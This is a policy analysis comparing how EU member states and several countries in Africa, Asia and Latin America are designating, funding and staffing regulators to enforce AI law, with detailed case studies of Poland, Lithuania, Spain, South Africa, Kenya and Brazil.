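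A government can create new bodies or use existing ones, and can appoint one market surveillance authority or many, as long as one of them acts as the single point of contact. The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises general-purpose models. Parisini and Dervishaj note that governments must review their authorities' resources every year and report on them to the Commission every two years.

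Governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities and set their rules on fines, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). An authority without such rules can investigate a company but can't fine it.

### Who met the deadline

In April 2025, Parisini and Dervishaj counted 19 member states that had taken no official legislative step. Most were still behind a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In early 2026, interface found that nine countries had designated their authorities, ten had draft laws or proposals, and eight had announced nothing. The Commission's list of contact points had only eight entries in March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

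The latest full count, dated 17 June 2026, comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Nine countries had appointed both kinds of authority, 12 were partway there, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed neither. Two thirds of EU countries were therefore still late ten months after the deadline, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Poland's new law has since raised the number of countries with both authorities to at least ten.

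All nine countries that had finished gave the work to existing bodies. Of these, only Italy has more than ten million people, and smaller governments may have had fewer agencies to satisfy. The legal route probably also affected how quickly countries finished. Ireland used a statutory instrument, which a minister can sign, and Hungary used a government decree, while Germany's bill still had to pass both houses of parliament. Hungary moved quickly but gave up some independence, because its market surveillance authority is the enterprise minister, who would have to decide whether to pursue companies that the government wants to attract.

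By contrast, all 27 countries have listed their fundamental rights bodies. Austria had listed 19 by June but had no market surveillance authority. Adding an existing ombudsman to a list takes a government almost no effort, so a complete list isn't evidence that anyone has begun to look at AI.

Official designations can also be hard to interpret. The B.T. newspaper article *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. Yet the Future of Life Institute lists a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that names three supervisors. Both could be right if the 2025 law doesn't cover the duties under the Act that began to apply in August 2026. A count of countries with designated regulators therefore doesn't show whether each one has an office that will accept complaints.

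### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that included postponing rules national authorities were supposed to enforce. Interface reports that the late appointment of those authorities was among the problems that prompted the proposal.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay them until technical standards were ready, while the European Parliament's draft report proposed fixed dates. The final version sets the deadline at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

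The delay affects the refused loan directly because the European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. For another year, no AI authority in any member state can hold a lender to the Act's high-risk rules. Applicants can still rely on older laws, which the Hamburg data protection commissioner used to fine a financial company in 2025.

The Omnibus also added a ninth banned practice, covering AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026. National authorities can now enforce the nine bans and the transparency duties that began in August. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, and deepfakes must carry a label. A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

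With a short list of duties, a new agency avoids the premature load bearing that Pritchett and colleagues warn about, in which an organisation is given tasks before it can handle them. The delay also gives Poland's commission 13 months between gaining its powers and taking on high-risk systems. But the delay rewards the governments that did nothing, because a minister who missed the 2025 deadline has good reason to think that the next one will move as well.

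### Poland's new commission

Poland is the only member state to have created a new body as its sole market surveillance authority, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (known in Poland as KRiBSI). After the finance ministry objected to paying for an independent support office, the digital ministry submitted two versions of the bill to a government committee. One kept the office as a separate legal entity, and the other moved its work into the digital ministry. In February 2026, the committee approved a draft based on the second version.

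The compromise cut the planned budget by 38% but the number of posts by only 30%, so the commission has about 11% less money for each post. Some of that reduction probably reflects savings on offices and administration, but the commission also has less room to match private-sector salaries. The government's impact assessment had listed the shortage of specialists as a main risk.

The move also changed who manages the staff. An earlier draft gave the commission's chair sole authority over personnel, but the late-February draft gave it to the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. Króliński (2026) points out in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* that the ministry would then run the staff and budget of a body meant to oversee the ministry's own field independently. The drafters included legal guarantees of independence for ministry employees working on the commission's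 behalf, but the commission has neither its own revenue nor control over hiring, two conditions that recur in studies of effective agencies in weak states. The European Commission is in a weak position to object, because its AI Office is also a unit inside a larger department.

The choice of the first chair raised the same worry. In September, 22 civil society groups called on parliament to publish the candidates' names and hold a public hearing (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, 2026). The only candidate at that point was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, 2026). Campaigners questioned her about independence at a public hearing in the Senate, and the lower house appointed her three days later. An outsider would have found it easier to show that the commission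 was independent, though Krzypkowska won't necessarily favour the ministry, and knowing its officials may help her get staff.

The commission's seven members are the chair, two deputies, and four people chosen by the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026). The data protection authority has no seat, although it enforces privacy law, which covers many of the same automated decisions. A case about a refused loan could therefore go before a commission with a member chosen by the financial regulator but nobody from the data protection authority.

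Since 28 October 2026, Polish law has allowed the commission to inspect and fine companies and public bodies, and to order them to stop using a dangerous system, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026). The commission can reduce penalties for organisations that report their own errors or cooperate. This suits a regulator with few inspectors because the organisations provide evidence that inspectors would otherwise have to find.

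Krzypkowska told the Senate hearing that the first inspections would cover software that judges employees' emotions and apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). Both are banned uses that the commission can already punish. She also gave priority to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision. On the day of her appointment, she named the labelling of deepfakes as the first task (Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026)). These are a lot of priorities for a body that was still being staffed, and a deputy minister had expected recruitment to continue through its first months.

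Complaints were arriving by the end of September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), a month before the commission could open an inspection. In early November KRiBSI's homepage had three news items, about its first meeting, the launch of its online services and recruitment for its advisory council. By late November Rzeczpospolita had published a guide to preparing for inspections, *Przed kontrolą KRiBSI. Jak uporządkować używanie AI w firmie* (2026). Such preparation could improve companies' conduct before anyone pays a fine, but the guide doesn't show how many companies followed its advice.

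### Lithuania's telecoms regulator

Lithuania also has a single market surveillance authority, but it gave the job to its existing Communications Regulatory Authority. Its Innovation Agency is the notifying authority. Lithuania is trying an option close to the one Poland's finance ministry suggested and the Polish government rejected.

Using an existing telecoms regulator, as Lithuania does, lets one team serve every sector without a new office or board. Lithuania had completed its appointments by early 2026, when Poland's bill had not yet reached parliament. The risk is that the regulator may put its familiar telecoms work ahead of complaints about hospitals or lenders. Nobody can yet tell whether this is happening, because there are no separate budget or staffing figures for its AI work. Its only known AI activity so far is sandbox pilots, and no fines under the Act have been publicly reported.

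Ten of the 27 EU countries have made a communications regulator their main or contact authority for AI, or plan to. Cyprus, Finland and Slovenia have done so, and Germany, Portugal and Romania are among those planning to. These regulators usually employ engineers and often collect fees from the companies they license, which may explain the choice. However, engineering skills and fee income don't help much with judging whether a scoring system discriminates against women.

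### Spain's early agency

Spain started first. In 2023, before the AI Act was in force, it created the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA), an autonomous agency attached to the digital ministry. In 2025, Parisini and Dervishaj still counted Spain among the countries that had taken no official step to appoint the authorities the Act requires. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute rated Spain's appointments as partly complete because the draft law naming the notifying authority had not passed.

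Spain set up its AI agency, AESIA, early, but this didn't settle who would enforce the law. AESIA is a market surveillance authority and Spain's contact point, working within a system of seven bodies that includes the data protection agency and the central bank. Layering the new agency onto existing regulators may serve a rejected loan applicant well, because the central bank already knows the lenders, but it weakens the argument that a new agency gives the public one place to complain.

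AESIA's staff of about 30 also lead and coordinate wider AI oversight, so they must divide their time between cases and work with the other regulators. AESIA has had longer to act than any other new AI agency in the EU, but no penalty under the Act has become public there either.

### France and Ireland

France plans to divide market surveillance among 14 existing bodies. The Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control, which polices consumer markets, would coordinate them and act as the contact point. The plan avoids the cost of a new agency, but it has been delayed and was still a legislative proposal in June 2026.

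Spreading enforcement across so many bodies leaves few specialists in each. If France hired 70 experts, as Poland plans to, and divided them equally, each body would have five. That might be enough for a banking supervisor that already examines lenders' models, but a regulator that handles two AI cases a year would struggle to keep five specialists busy.

Ireland took no official step before April 2025 but had appointed its authorities by September. Interface counts 13 market surveillance authorities, while the Future of Life Institute, which cites the statutory instrument, counts 15. The institute's figure is more recent, and the difference may come from bodies with more than one role under the Act. Fifteen is a lot for a country of about five million people. If each authority hired two specialists, Ireland would need 30, as many people as AESIA employed in total.

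Ireland chose to coordinate its 15 authorities through a National AI Office, which was due to open by 2 August 2026. The office is meant to lend them technical experts, run a sandbox, and take over from the enterprise minister as the EU's contact point, but it has no market surveillance powers. This resembles the central pool of experts that supporters of a coordinator recommend, and its success depends on whether the authorities ask for help. None of them is publicly known to have issued a fine under the Act.

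*EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that member states were struggling to manage fragmented regulators with limited capacity, and that officials saw no quick solution. Countries that split enforcement among several authorities also have to agree on a position before meetings of the European AI Board, where each country has one representative. A country with a single authority can skip that step.

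### What the comparison can measure so far

| Country | Who polices AI systems | Known money and staff | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | One new commission | About 27 million zloty (€6.2 million) a year; 70 posts planned by 2027 | Powers since October 2026 |
| Lithuania | One existing telecoms regulator | No separate figure | Authorities appointed by early 2026 |
| Spain | Seven bodies, including the new AESIA | About 30 staff at AESIA in mid-2025 | Agency created in 2023; law still a draft in June 2026 |
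| France | 14 existing bodies planned | No separate figure | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies and a coordinating office | No separate figure | Authorities appointed in September 2025; office due by August 2026 |

The countries differ most clearly in speed. Ireland went from no official step to a complete list in at most five months. Poland, which had already taken legislative steps by April 2025, needed at least 18 months before its commission could inspect anyone. France, like Ireland, chose existing bodies but took longer. Creating a new agency adds some steps, such as finding a budget and appointing a chair, but disagreements within a government can delay any design.

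Costs are harder to compare. Poland's budget is public because its new body needed its own. Where existing regulators absorb the work, precise comparisons are difficult, according to interface, and dispersed systems can look cheaper than they are. If an Irish regulator moved three investigators from ordinary cases to AI, the national budget would not rise, but the regulator would have three fewer people for its older duties. The American Acid Rain study detected this kind of enforcement dilution by counting inspections.

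Researchers also disagree about which countries belong to which model. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classifies 67% of 30 jurisdictions, three of them outside the EU, as federated and 26.7% as centralised. The eight centralised ones include Spain, the Netherlands and Germany, but not Lithuania or Poland, the only two countries where interface found a single market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute describes the Dutch plan, which has ten authorities, as decentralised. Cabas Arráiz seems to look for a leading body, while interface counts the bodies with market surveillance powers. The paper's database also contains 41 market surveillance authorities, fewer than the 51 that interface counts in existing or planned systems in France, Ireland, Latvia and Sweden alone. A test of whether centralised enforcement works better could therefore give different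 results depending on which source's labels it used.

Deterrence will take longer to measure. The rules that matter most for lending and hiring don't apply until December 2027, so cases brought before then will mostly concern banned practices and labelling. A later comparison would also have to account for governments having chosen their own enforcement designs. If Lithuania caught more breaches per inspector than France, the reason might be its smaller market rather than its enforcement design.

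The reports that governments must send the Commission every two years could help show whether dispersed enforcement saves money. Each should state the authorities' funding and staffing, which researchers could compare with the number of ordinary cases the same regulators closed before and after taking on AI. If Ireland's 15 bodies kept up their older work while opening AI cases, a dispersed system would look like much better value than it can today. If they closed fewer ordinary cases, part of the apparent saving over Poland's separate budget would come from doing less of their older work.

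The European record gives countries with weaker enforcement a reason to keep existing agencies' powers in force while they set up anything new. Poland's commission received its powers almost 15 months late, even though it had a legal deadline, a committed ministry and a functioning civil service. In the meantime, a rejected borrower in Warsaw could turn only to the older regulators.

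## What Kenya, South Africa and other countries with stretched regulators have proposed

Several countries outside Europe are still deciding who should oversee AI. In April 2026 South Africa's communications department proposed seven new AI bodies without a budget for any of them. Kenyan legislators are considering a bill for an AI commissioner, and Brazil's Senate has voted to build its system around the country's existing data protection authority. For now, borrowers in these countries still depend on older agencies to handle complaints.

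### South Africa's seven new bodies

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) runs to 86 pages and covers everything from school curricula to supercomputers. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, counted seven proposed oversight bodies in it:

- a National AI Commission or Office to coordinate policy and monitor progress
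- an AI Ethics Board to enforce standards on bias, privacy and fairness
- an AI Regulatory Authority to monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates
- an AI Ombudsperson to hear people's challenges to automated decisions
- a National AI Safety Institute to write safety guidelines
- an AI-powered monitoring centre
- an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI when it is hard to establish who is liable

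Suppose a South African lender refuses a loan because software gave the applicant a low score. The Information Regulator can already act, because Section 71 of the country's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The National Credit Regulator, which registers lenders, may also have an interest. Under the draft, the Ombudsperson could hear the applicant's challenge while the Regulatory Authority audited the software and the Ethics Board looked into bias. Both the board and the Information Regulator would deal with privacy. The department also wanted an independent body to certify high-stakes systems, but didn't make clear whether this would be the Regulatory Authority or an eighth institution.

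The department planned a National AI Regulatory Forum to coordinate oversight. Its members would include the Information Regulator, the communications, competition and financial regulators, the central bank and the trade department. TechCentral's list of members does not include the National Credit Regulator, though the trade department oversees it. It also omits the regulator of medicines and medical devices, even though the department planning the forum chose healthcare as a priority sector.

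This is a clear case of layering, since the older regulators would keep their powers and some would get extra work. The communications regulator, Icasa, would oversee the ethical use of AI in telecoms and broadcasting. The department also wanted to strengthen the Information Regulator's work against misinformation, which would be a large addition for an agency whose budget is falling after inflation. The draft therefore risked diluting enforcement both by giving old agencies more work and by creating new ones that would compete with them for staff.

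### Duties before money

The draft has no budget figures for the new bodies. If each cost half as much as the Information Regulator, all seven would need about R490 million a year, three and a half times what the regulator receives. The total might be lower, since an ethics board can consist of part-time members, but the compensation fund could cost far more.

The department modelled that fund on the Road Accident Fund, which pays victims of car crashes. A levy on petrol and diesel finances the road fund, but its debts to claimants have far outgrown its assets. AI has no obvious equivalent to fuel that a government could tax. The AI fund would also receive the hardest cases, because the department meant it for harms where liability is unclear. Officials would have to decide whether a system caused the harm, which would require the same scarce specialists that the Regulatory Authority would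 need.

A more basic problem with the timetable was that rules for high-risk uses could have taken effect before anyone had hired people to enforce them, and existing regulators would have had to fill in. The department was to finalise the policy in the first year, 2025/26. In the second, it would put the high-risk rules into effect while beginning to design the institutions and look for money. The department also published the draft for comment on 10 April, after the first year had ended on 31 March, the last day of South Africa's financial year.

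The department seems to have known that money was short. It justified one of its options for regulation, a "guardrails" approach, by citing the country's "resource-constrained and uncertain environment". Under this approach the government sets outer limits and leaves organisations to manage AI within them, which would suit a state with few inspectors. The department proposed the seven new bodies in the same document and did not choose between them and the guardrails approach.

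### Two readings of one document

Commentators disagreed about what kind of plan South Africa had proposed. TechCentral described a large new bureaucracy, while TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026) described a country that had declined to create a new regulator and relied on those already working in each sector. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (February 2026) likewise described the government as having preferred several regulators to a single one.

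Both readings have support in the text. The explanatory note and the conclusion leave much of the work to sector strategies, while the list of new bodies appears deep in a chapter on ethics. The department called the document a work in progress. The new bodies might have had little power anyway, since Daily Maverick (2025) had earlier quoted a department official, in October 2025, as ruling out legislation and offering each sector a menu of options instead. Without a statute, an AI Regulatory Authority could publish guidance and audit companies that volunteered, but it couldn't force a lender to hand over its software or fine one that refused. The published draft did allow for legislation in some sectors.

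Werksmans' *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026), another law firm's commentary, called the institutional design a recipe for "overlap, turf disputes, and diluted accountability" and warned that the new institutions might lack money, people and political independence. It also criticised how the draft borrows from the EU's AI Act, sorting AI systems by risk but leaving future regulations and sector strategies to settle which ones count as high-risk. Werksmans still thought the document creditable, and as a firm that advises companies it has an interest in clear rules and few regulators. Its concern about resources is the stronger one, because the Information Regulator's record supports it.

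### A withdrawal over footnotes

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication, because its reference list contained sources that did not exist. This left no time to test the design in public debate. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, reports that he thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-written citations without checking them. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy.

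The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that ministers thought seven bodies were too many, but it is some evidence of limited capacity. The department, which would have coordinated the regulators' forum, had put an 86-page policy through an impact assessment, committees of senior officials and the cabinet without anyone noticing its invented sources. One lapse doesn't prove that a department is weak, but checking a reference is much easier than checking a credit-scoring system.

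In May, Malatsi appointed a seven-member panel of experts. ITWeb reported that the panel would advise him while a team in his department redrafted the policy. The panel can catch errors, but the drafting still depends on the department's own staff. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) gave a timetable of cabinet consideration in November and publication in January.

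In July, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that the government would now provide guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. The change is smaller than the headline suggests, because the April draft already included sector strategies. The government has not yet published the new text, so it is unknown whether it will keep any of the seven bodies.

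The timetable has since slipped. Malatsi said in September that the draft would reach the cabinet by the end of the financial year, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. In late October van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, confirmed that the cabinet was due to receive it in March 2027, with public comment only afterwards. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reported that the text would not be published before then. When Parliament's communications committee asked about the redraft in November, officials said they had no mandate to brief it. The committee's members are now considering a dedicated AI act, according to Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

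If the department keeps its original sequence, it would finalise the policy in 2027/28, seek funding in 2028/29 and reach full implementation in 2029/30, two years later than it first planned. Until then, people whom an algorithm treats unfairly will have to rely on the existing regulators. Olorunju (2026), in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation*, argues that these regulators are partly the right place to start. She thinks the country has enough laws but applies them badly, with several bodies claiming the same responsibilities, and she wants a hybrid framework that settles who does what without duplicating structures. The Academy of Science of South Africa, in a statement on the withdrawal (ASSAf (2026)), also asked for fragmentation among institutions to be fixed. Neither proposal requires a new regulator, but both require someone with the authority to tell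 agencies which cases are theirs, which a voluntary forum lacks.

### Kenya's AI commissioner

Kenya has gone further towards a binding law. The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, an independent corporate body with its own enforcement powers. An earlier bill, the Robotics and AI Society Bill, failed. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, has published a commentary on the 2026 bill.

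The commissioner could audit AI systems, monitor them after release, demand records, and issue enforcement notices and administrative fines. An expert committee would advise on new trends, ethical guidelines and the effect of AI on jobs. The office would also write standards, run regulatory sandboxes, advise the national and county governments, and teach the public about AI. That is a lot for a new agency, and a small staff would be tempted to start with education and guidance, which are easier to complete and report than an audit of a lender.

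The bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans those whose risk is unacceptable. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation would have to assess the system's risks and its effect on human rights. CIPIT's description of this duty doesn't mention approval by the commissioner. If approval isn't required, organisations wouldn't have to wait in a queue as they would under a licensing scheme, and the commissioner's office could choose which assessments to read. But CIPIT found no clear criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk. A lender who guessed wrongly could commit a serious offence, and the official who decided afterwards would have a great deal of discretion.

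The penalties rely heavily on criminal law:

| Type of offence | Examples | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Using a banned system, skipping a high-risk assessment, misusing AI in the public sector, distributing unauthorised synthetic media | 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both |
| Other | Breaking transparency rules or ethical guidelines, obstructing the commissioner | 1 million shillings (about $7,800), six months in prison, or both |

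Criminal cases take longer than administrative fines because prosecutors have to agree to bring them and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the commissioner would probably depend on administrative fines for ordinary breaches. For a bank or a foreign software company, 5 million shillings is a small cost. Inflation will also reduce its value, as it did with Argentina's maximum privacy fine, unless parliament raises the amount.

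Making it a crime to break ethical guidelines is riskier. The commissioner's office would help write the guidelines, so officials could widen a criminal offence without going back to parliament. This fits Pritchett's account of rules that officials can't apply to everyone and politicians can use against their enemies. The approaching elections add to the danger. TechCabal notes that the bill targets manipulated media ahead of them, and it carries criminal penalties for deepfakes made without the subject's consent. A commissioner with ten investigators and a thousand complaints about fake videos would have to choose which to pursue. If the commissioner pursued only the opposition's videos, it would be hard to tell this apart from ordinary triage.

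### Who already does the work

The bill's commissioner would work in areas that at least four Kenyan agencies already cover. CIPIT asks whether an existing body, such as the data protection office, could take on the new functions instead.

| Existing agency | What it already controls | Where the AI commissioner would overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Automated decisions about people, and assessments of high-risk uses of personal data | Impact assessments, transparency and complaints about scoring systems |
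| Central Bank of Kenya | Banks' licences and, since 2022, those of digital lenders | Audits of software that decides on loans |
| Communications Authority | Telecoms and broadcasting licences | Synthetic media and deepfakes |
| National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation | Licences for research | Sandboxes and tests of experimental systems |

A digital lender that wants to score applicants from their phone records, for example, may have to assess the risk to their personal data under the Data Protection Act. Under the AI bill it would also have to assess risks and effects on human rights. The central bank decides whether it may lend. If an applicant complains, the data protection office and the AI commissioner could each demand the same files, or each could wait for the other to act. South Korea's rule on duties already met under another law would remove much of this duplication,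 as would a single assessment form that both offices accepted.

The bill would let the commissioner delegate powers to other regulators. This could work well for lenders, because the central bank already knows them and can threaten to revoke their licences. But delegation alone wouldn't give the central bank an examiner who understands the software, and the bank might never use the power. The commissioner would need to provide staff or money along with the power, and be able to take the power back after a fixed time.

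The case for giving the work to the data protection office is that it already has staff, complaint procedures and experience in court, and its law covers many of the same decisions. It issued its own draft guidance on AI in July 2026, without waiting for the bill. But it formally rules on few of the complaints it receives, and giving it responsibility for AI without new staff would lengthen its queue. A separate commissioner would need its own office and managers, paid for by the same treasury. A commissioner makes more sense if the government will fund a new body but not the existing office, or if the data office's leaders don't want the work.

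The bill covers some harms that fall outside data protection, such as a faulty medical program that uses no identifiable records or the effect of automation on jobs. But CIPIT complains that the bill's detailed offences deal mainly with synthetic media, which is only one kind of AI harm, and that its risk categories aren't based on how Kenyans already use AI.

### A bill ahead of the policy

Kenya's information ministry has been preparing a national policy on AI and emerging technologies since November 2025, and hadn't finished it when legislators tabled the bill. Kenya already has a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. The ministry is therefore planning the institutions for AI while members of parliament plan one of their own. CIPIT thinks the policy should have come first and supplied the basis for the law.

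The order matters because a ministry has little reason to argue for the budget of a commissioner it never planned for. But a ministry that prefers to oversee AI itself can also use the objection as an excuse to leave its policy unfinished for years. A shorter bill could avoid both problems by giving powers over lending software to an agency that already has a budget, and leaving the general framework until the ministry finishes its policy.

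CIPIT also cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which in June 2024 gave Kenya 8.79 out of 100 overall and 6.03 on human rights. The low score supports the claim that Kenya's AI governance has gaps, but raising it would be a poor goal. The index gives credit for laws and frameworks, so passing the bill could improve Kenya's score before the commissioner had examined any systems. The bill has not become law, and Kenya still has no AI commissioner.

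### Nigeria's licences

Nigeria's proposed National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would demand more of officials than Kenya's. According to TechCabal, it would require licences, audits and annual impact assessments for high-risk AI systems in surveillance, finance and public administration. As a hypothetical example, if 400 organisations needed a licence and each application took 40 working days to examine, the first round would take 16,000 working days, or a year's work for 80 examiners. Nigeria's data protection commission already struggles to get companies to file compliance reports, which is an easier task. Evidence on building permits suggests that many companies would arrange exceptions while honest applicants waited.

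Nigeria could keep the audits and drop most of the licences. Officials could then choose a few lenders and government departments to start with.

### Four plans short of money

Bangladesh's draft AI policy, like South Africa's, proposes seven bodies. The former officials Chowdhury and Das expect such bodies to begin with staff on loan from ministries. If each borrowed ten officials, the ministries would lose 70 people before the bodies handled any cases. Bangladesh also has little experience to build on, because it had no general data protection law until an interim government issued one by ordinance in November 2025. It would therefore be setting up its first data protection authority and its AI bodies at about the same time, and both would need the few lawyers and engineers who understand automated decisions. If the data authority opened first, the AI bodies could at least learn from its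 experience.

Rwanda estimated that its 2023 national AI policy would cost $76.5 million, of which the government had raised $1.2 million at the time, or about 1.6%. Most of the policy concerns skills, data and the use of AI in public services, so the shortfall doesn't measure how much oversight Rwanda lacks. Its plan for institutions is modest, with a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry to coordinate the work. The cybersecurity authority already enforces the data protection law.

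Since then, outside money has gone mainly to using AI. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary health clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is far more than the policy had raised in 2023. If the clinics' software misses an illness, Rwanda will need health officials who can find out why, and donors could pay for some of them from the same grants. Setting aside 2% of the $50 million would provide $1 million for independent checks.

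Ghana's strategy for 2023 to 2033 also proposed a Responsible AI Office. Ghana has had a data protection law since 2012, so its data protection commission has had more time than most in Africa to build its staff. In late 2025 the government opened consultation on several technology bills, including one on emerging technologies and a new data protection bill. Working on both bills together gives the government a chance to decide which office handles complaints about automated decisions. If different teams draft the bills without consulting each other, two offices could end up responsible for the same complaint.

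Indonesia's 2022 data protection law called for an agency answering to the president. Companies had two years to comply, until October 2024, but a year after that deadline the government still hadn't set up the agency, and the communications ministry was filling in. In August 2025 the same ministry released a draft AI roadmap and ethical guidelines. The roadmap included a proposed AI investment fund for 2027 to 2029.

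Bank customers in Indonesia have had somewhat more protection. In April 2025 the country's financial regulator issued guidance on how banks should govern AI. It could do this because it already had staff, a budget and licensed companies to address. Job applicants have no comparable regulator to protect them, so relying on Indonesia's existing regulators to oversee AI covers its use by banks but not by recruiters.

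### Brazil's coordinator

Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would have an agency that already works, the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), coordinate a system of regulators instead of creating a new one. The central bank, the health regulator and others would supervise AI in their own fields, and the ANPD would have full powers in sectors without a regulator. This would address a concern of critics of the sectoral model, because businesses such as recruiters and letting agencies would have an enforcer even if nobody else supervised them. Fines could reach R$50 million or 2% of turnover for each breach.

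The record of Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, is mixed. In 2023 it issued its first fine, R$14,400, to a small telemarketing company. A year later it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI and set a daily fine for disobedience. Meta suspended the practice, and the ANPD lifted the ban within two months, after the company agreed to changes such as clearer notices. The ANPD did this under the privacy law, without an AI statute, but Meta has millions of Brazilian users and so had more to lose than a developer with no business in Brazil.

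Coordinating other regulators is harder than enforcing one's own law. The central bank is older, richer and more powerful than the ANPD, and may not welcome its instructions. Congress has also given the ANPD other work, including enforcing a 2025 law to protect children online. In September 2025 the government turned the ANPD into a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts. If it fills them, Brazil will have matched new duties with new staff, as Denmark's environmental agency usually does. But if most of the new staff work on children's safety, AI complaints will take longer to handle. The Senate has passed the AI bill, but the Chamber of Deputies must also pass it before it becomes law.

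### How much the region copies Europe

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". It can happen because companies apply one standard everywhere or because governments write similar laws. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung judged that the EU's AI rules could spread in both ways. Latin American bills give some support to the second. Brazil's Senate bill and the one Chile's government introduced in May 2024 both sort AI systems by level of risk and put the heaviest duties on the riskiest.

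These countries borrowed much less from the EU when choosing an enforcer, because the EU leaves that choice to each member state. Chile's government wanted its new data protection agency to supervise AI, but the law creating that agency was not due to take effect until 1 December 2026. Peru passed an AI law in 2023, approved detailed rules in September 2025, and made the digital government office under the prime minister the lead authority. That office also promotes the use of technology across the state, so it has a conflict of interest when a ministry's system fails.

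The Brazilian bill would also give people affected by high-risk systems a right to contest a decision and have a person review it, which the EU provides mostly through privacy law. A rejected loan applicant could use that right without knowing anything about risk categories. But the lender would have to hire reviewers, and someone would have to check that they did more than repeat the system's score.

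A legislature can copy the EU's risk levels fairly easily, but applying them takes a lot of a regulator's resources. In the EU, companies, auditors and standards bodies share the work of checking high-risk systems, but it still postponed those duties until December 2027. A poorer country that copies the categories on the original timetable would be asking its officials to do work that European officials decided they weren't ready for.

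### What the plans add, replace and pay for

| Country | Status | What it adds | What happens to older agencies | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Draft withdrawn in April 2026; redraft unpublished | Seven bodies and a forum in the withdrawn draft | Keep their powers; some get new duties | No figures |
| Kenya | Bill | An independent AI commissioner | Data protection office still enforces its own law | Depends on the treasury |
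| Nigeria | Bill | Licences, audits and yearly assessments | Data protection commission also plans to regulate AI | No separate figure |
| Bangladesh | Draft policy | Seven bodies | First data protection authority starting at about the same time | No separate figure |
| Rwanda | Policy adopted in 2023 | A coordinating office in the ministry | Cybersecurity authority enforces data protection | $1.2 million of $76.5 million raised in 2023 |
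| Ghana | Strategy for 2023–2033; technology bills published in 2025 | A coordinating office | Data protection law under revision | No separate figure |
| Indonesia | Draft roadmap in 2025 | Ethical guidelines and an investment fund | Financial regulator guides banks; data protection agency still missing in late 2025 | Proposed fund has no settled amount |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in 2024 | Coordination by the ANPD | Sector regulators supervise their own fields | 200 posts created at the ANPD in 2025, shared with other duties |

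None of the plans would clearly abolish an older regulator or take away its powers. Leaving the old powers in place protects the public if the new body fails or never opens. It also means a new office saves no money, so each plan needs either more money from the national budget or a cut elsewhere. Only Rwanda stated a total cost, and only Brazil set a specific number of posts to go with the coordinator's growing duties.

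South Africa's department has a second chance to cost its plans in the redraft. It could state how many investigators each proposed body would have and which department's budget would pay them. It could also show what the same money would do at the Information Regulator, which already has the power to act on the refused loan. Seven small bodies would cost an illustrative R490 million a year, and adding that sum to the regulator's budget would raise it to four and a half times its present size. If the treasury would not agree to that increase, it is unlikely to pay for the seven bodies either.

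## Who can oversee the most capable AI models

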